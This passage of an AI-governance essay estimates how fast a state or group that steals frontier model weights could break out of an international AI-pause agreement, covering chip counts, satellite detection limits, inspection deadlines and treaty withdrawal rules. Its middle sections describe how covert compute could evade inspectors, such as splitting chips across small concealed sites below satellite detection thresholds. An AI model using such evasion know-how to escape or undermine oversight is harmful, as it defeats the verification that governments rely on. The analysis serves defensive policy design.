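| 1 | 30 times | 1,818 | 437 | 118 |

An exponent of 1 means that speed is proportional to compute, as tlevin assumed. The 0.7 comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate, reported in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If 0.7 is closer to the truth than Gan's 0.5, the thief needs about two and a half times as long.

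The equation also leaves out the final training run. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take the 500,000-chip project about two years, so the 11 months would be far too short unless the thief also found more efficient methods.

Other assumptions make the thief too slow. Gan's leader spends only half its compute on research, while a covert project could spend nearly all of it. A thief with a thirtieth of the leader's chips would then have a fifteenth of the leader's research compute, which would shorten the times in Gan's row by about 30%. A thief might also find some of the research already done. Forethought notes that under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms before officials decide which are too dangerous to use, so a cheat could quickly adopt the banned ones.

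### How the two cases fit together

Using Gan's exponent, a thief that steals an Automated Coder needs more than 14 years to reach TED-AI. This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that a covert project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The two estimates aren't independent, because Gan's model uses the group's figures. A thief that steals a model at 0.8 needs less than a year, and this is the kind of breakout that Clymer and colleagues warned about.

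The thief has the same chips in both cases. People who think scarce chips would stop a thief and people who think a stolen model would allow a quick breakout could therefore both be right, if they have models of different capability levels in mind. A government could reasonably worry little about the theft of an early research model but a great deal about one close to TED-AI.

The calculation also suggests that stealing the leading model could save far more time than downloading an open one. Suppose a treaty freezes development when the leader reaches 0.5 and the best open model is six months behind on the leader's path, at about 0.18. A project would need 108 months starting from the open model, compared with 42 from the stolen one. If the freeze came at 0.8, the open model would be at 0.26, and the project would need 87 months with the open model, compared with 11 with the stolen one.

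In the ten-day research cycle, by contrast, a six-month lag made almost no difference, because a better model didn't shorten the experiments. The two answers differ so much because Gan's equation assumes that a better model speeds up all research, including any part that depends on experiments. The research cycle is the better guide if a better model mostly writes code faster, but Gan's equation may be closer if the model chooses much more informative experiments.

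### When an agreement starts

The AI Futures Project would worry much more about covert projects if Plan A started at the Automated Coder or later. The calculation suggests this is because a later freeze leaves the thief closer to TED-AI. If AI is frozen when the Automated Coder arrives, the thief needs 173 months to reach TED-AI. If the freeze comes 15 months later, the leader's model is at 0.5 and the thief needs 42 months. Just over two months after that, the model is at 0.8 and the thief needs only 11 months. Even a short delay in the last stage of negotiations could therefore remove most of the time available to detect and respond to a breakout.

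A thief that starts later could also have more chips. If it always had a thirtieth of the leader's research compute at the time, it would have nearly six times as many chips at month 15 as at the beginning. Its breakout from 0.5 would then take about 17 months instead of 42, and its breakout from 0.8 would take about four months instead of 11.

Starting early doesn't protect Plan A for its whole life, because the ceiling is close to TED-AI from the mid-2030s. If a thief stole a model at 0.9 then, the thief would need five months with Gan's exponent or 13 months with an exponent of 0.7. The plan would then depend on keeping the weights secure, or on being sure that no hidden project existed to use them. One of the plan's authors expects lie detectors and better verification methods to provide that assurance by 2040, which might be too late for a theft in 2036.

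### Adjusting the ceiling, the chips and the inspections

*AI breakout time* proposes a breakout time of two to three years, which in this calculation would put the ceiling between 0.54 and 0.65. A ceiling of 0.79 would give only one year. At full speed, a leading developer would get from 0.54 to 0.79 in less than two months, so negotiators couldn't expect to stop at exactly the right point. They also couldn't measure F directly, and they don't know the exponent. For a three-year breakout, the ceiling would be 0.16 with an exponent of 0.25 and 0.76 with an exponent of 0.7. Stopping well below the best estimate would be safer, but it would mean giving up AI that might have been safe to use.

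A ceiling might also need to change after a leak. If someone released an open model above the ceiling, the same proposal would cut the number of chips anyone may hold. In Gan's equation, raising the best available model from 0.5 to 0.6 would shorten the thief's breakout from 42 months to 29. To restore the 42 months, officials would have to halve the thief's chips, but they can reduce only the chips they know about, and a covert project's chips are hidden. Lower limits on legal owners would help mainly by leaving fewer chips to divert and making large sites easier to notice.

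Finding the hidden chips would have a larger effect. The next table uses Gan's exponent and treats a thirtieth of the leader's research compute as equal to 500,000 H100e, the amount the covert project has in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

| Hidden chips | Months from F = 0 | Months from F = 0.5 | Months from F = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 173 | 42 | 11 |
| 100,000 H100e | 388 | 93 | 25 |
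| 10,000 H100e | 1,226 | 295 | 80 |

The time in the bottom row is probably too short. It comes from applying the square-root rule to a project 1,500 times smaller than the leader, and it leaves out a final training run that could take years.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100e if it isn't deliberately hidden. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container. In the one test they cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

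Deliberate hiding makes detection much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider the larger size difficult to hide. A project with 500,000 H100e could also split them among 50 sites of 10,000 each. It would have trouble training one large model across all the sites, but it could run AI researchers and small experiments at separate sites.

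Inspectors would probably have to rely on informants and records as well as satellites, and how quickly they must find a project depends on the ceiling. To have a 90% chance of finding the 500,000-chip project before it reached TED-AI, they would need an average detection time of about 75 months if the thief started from F = 0, 18 months from 0.5 and five months from 0.8. These figures don't include time to respond. If governments needed six months for that, the average detection time for a thief starting from 0.8 would have to be a little over two months.

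A fixed deadline for detection can also become useless as a pause continues. Gan's example is a rule that inspectors must find cheating within a year. If the follower starts cheating 12 months into the pause, it catches up in 8.6 months. Inspectors who find the programme after ten months would meet the deadline but be too late. Gan suggests shortening the deadline over time or scheduling the pause to end earlier.

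The agreement could also require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's main example, this requirement would keep both countries willing to cooperate until month 25.5 instead of 18.9, because complying would be safer and therefore worth more. It wouldn't slow a thief down, but it might justify spending more on inspections.

The kind of response matters too. In Gan's model, a country that discovers a breach restarts its own AI development. With its initial research compute, the leader could get from 0.8 to TED-AI in about two months, so it could beat a thief who needs 11 months if it discovered the breach within nine. But it would be doing what the agreement was meant to prevent, and in the scenario behind Gan's model, a full-speed race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. Shutting down the hidden chips would be much safer if the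 other parties could find them all.

### When a party leaves

When a state leaves a treaty openly, the time the other parties have to respond depends on how much warning they get and how soon the state can start its breakout. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit rules of earlier treaties and proposes some for a cap on training compute. The proposal assumes that NATO's members and China have signed the agreement and can't shut down one another's chips.

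Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties still couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could also leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The four-month notice period is meant to protect members from a state outside the agreement. If that state suddenly acquired enough chips to match the members, they would need to be free to respond before it could use those chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke wouldn't bind members for longer than that. This is fairly short compared with other treaties. START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, required six months' notice, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required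 two years.

If the danger is the departing member itself, the others would want more warning. A state with as much research compute as Gan's leader, and no growth in that compute, would need about 32 months to reach TED-AI from F = 0, eight from 0.5 and two from 0.8. Four months' notice is longer than the breakout from 0.8 and half as long as the one from 0.5. The notice helps only if the state really waits. A state that had stolen a better model could use the notice period to get it running and plan its experiments, and inspectors would find this hard to see.

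The 12-month notice period in MIRI's draft gives the remaining members more protection but makes it harder to leave legally. Finke warns that restricting members' sovereignty too much makes violations more likely. A government that wants to leave but can't leave quickly might start a covert project instead, and the others would lose the warning that an open departure gives them. Even so, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

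Withdrawal rules have often led to disputes. In 1993, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it changed its mind before the notice period ended. It left in 2003, and the United Nations doesn't recognise that withdrawal as legitimate. Under an AI agreement, members might spend the notice period arguing about whether a state's departure was valid while that state prepared its breakout.

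Another problem with a fixed end date is that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could prepare for it. A government could also time a theft for the last months, when it would soon be free to run the model on all its chips. But a longer term gives the agreement more time to break down. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 48% chance that Plan A breaks down within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance over a five-year term would be about 28%.

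An open breakout also gets faster if legal chips keep accumulating. Forethought calculates that Plan A would increase the world's compute about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If ten times the compute gives five times the speed, as the AI Futures Project estimates, an intelligence explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. One that would have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040, which would leave governments no time to meet or to wait for a notice period to expire.

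Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips at first and letting methods improve slowly. The parties could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, but reversing an early expansion would mean destroying valuable data centres and factories. To limit how much covert projects gain from leaked methods, Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only at large scale and designing legal AI to run very inefficiently on a covert project's hardware. A stolen model would then be less useful to a thief, at least until it had rewritten its own code for the thief's chips.
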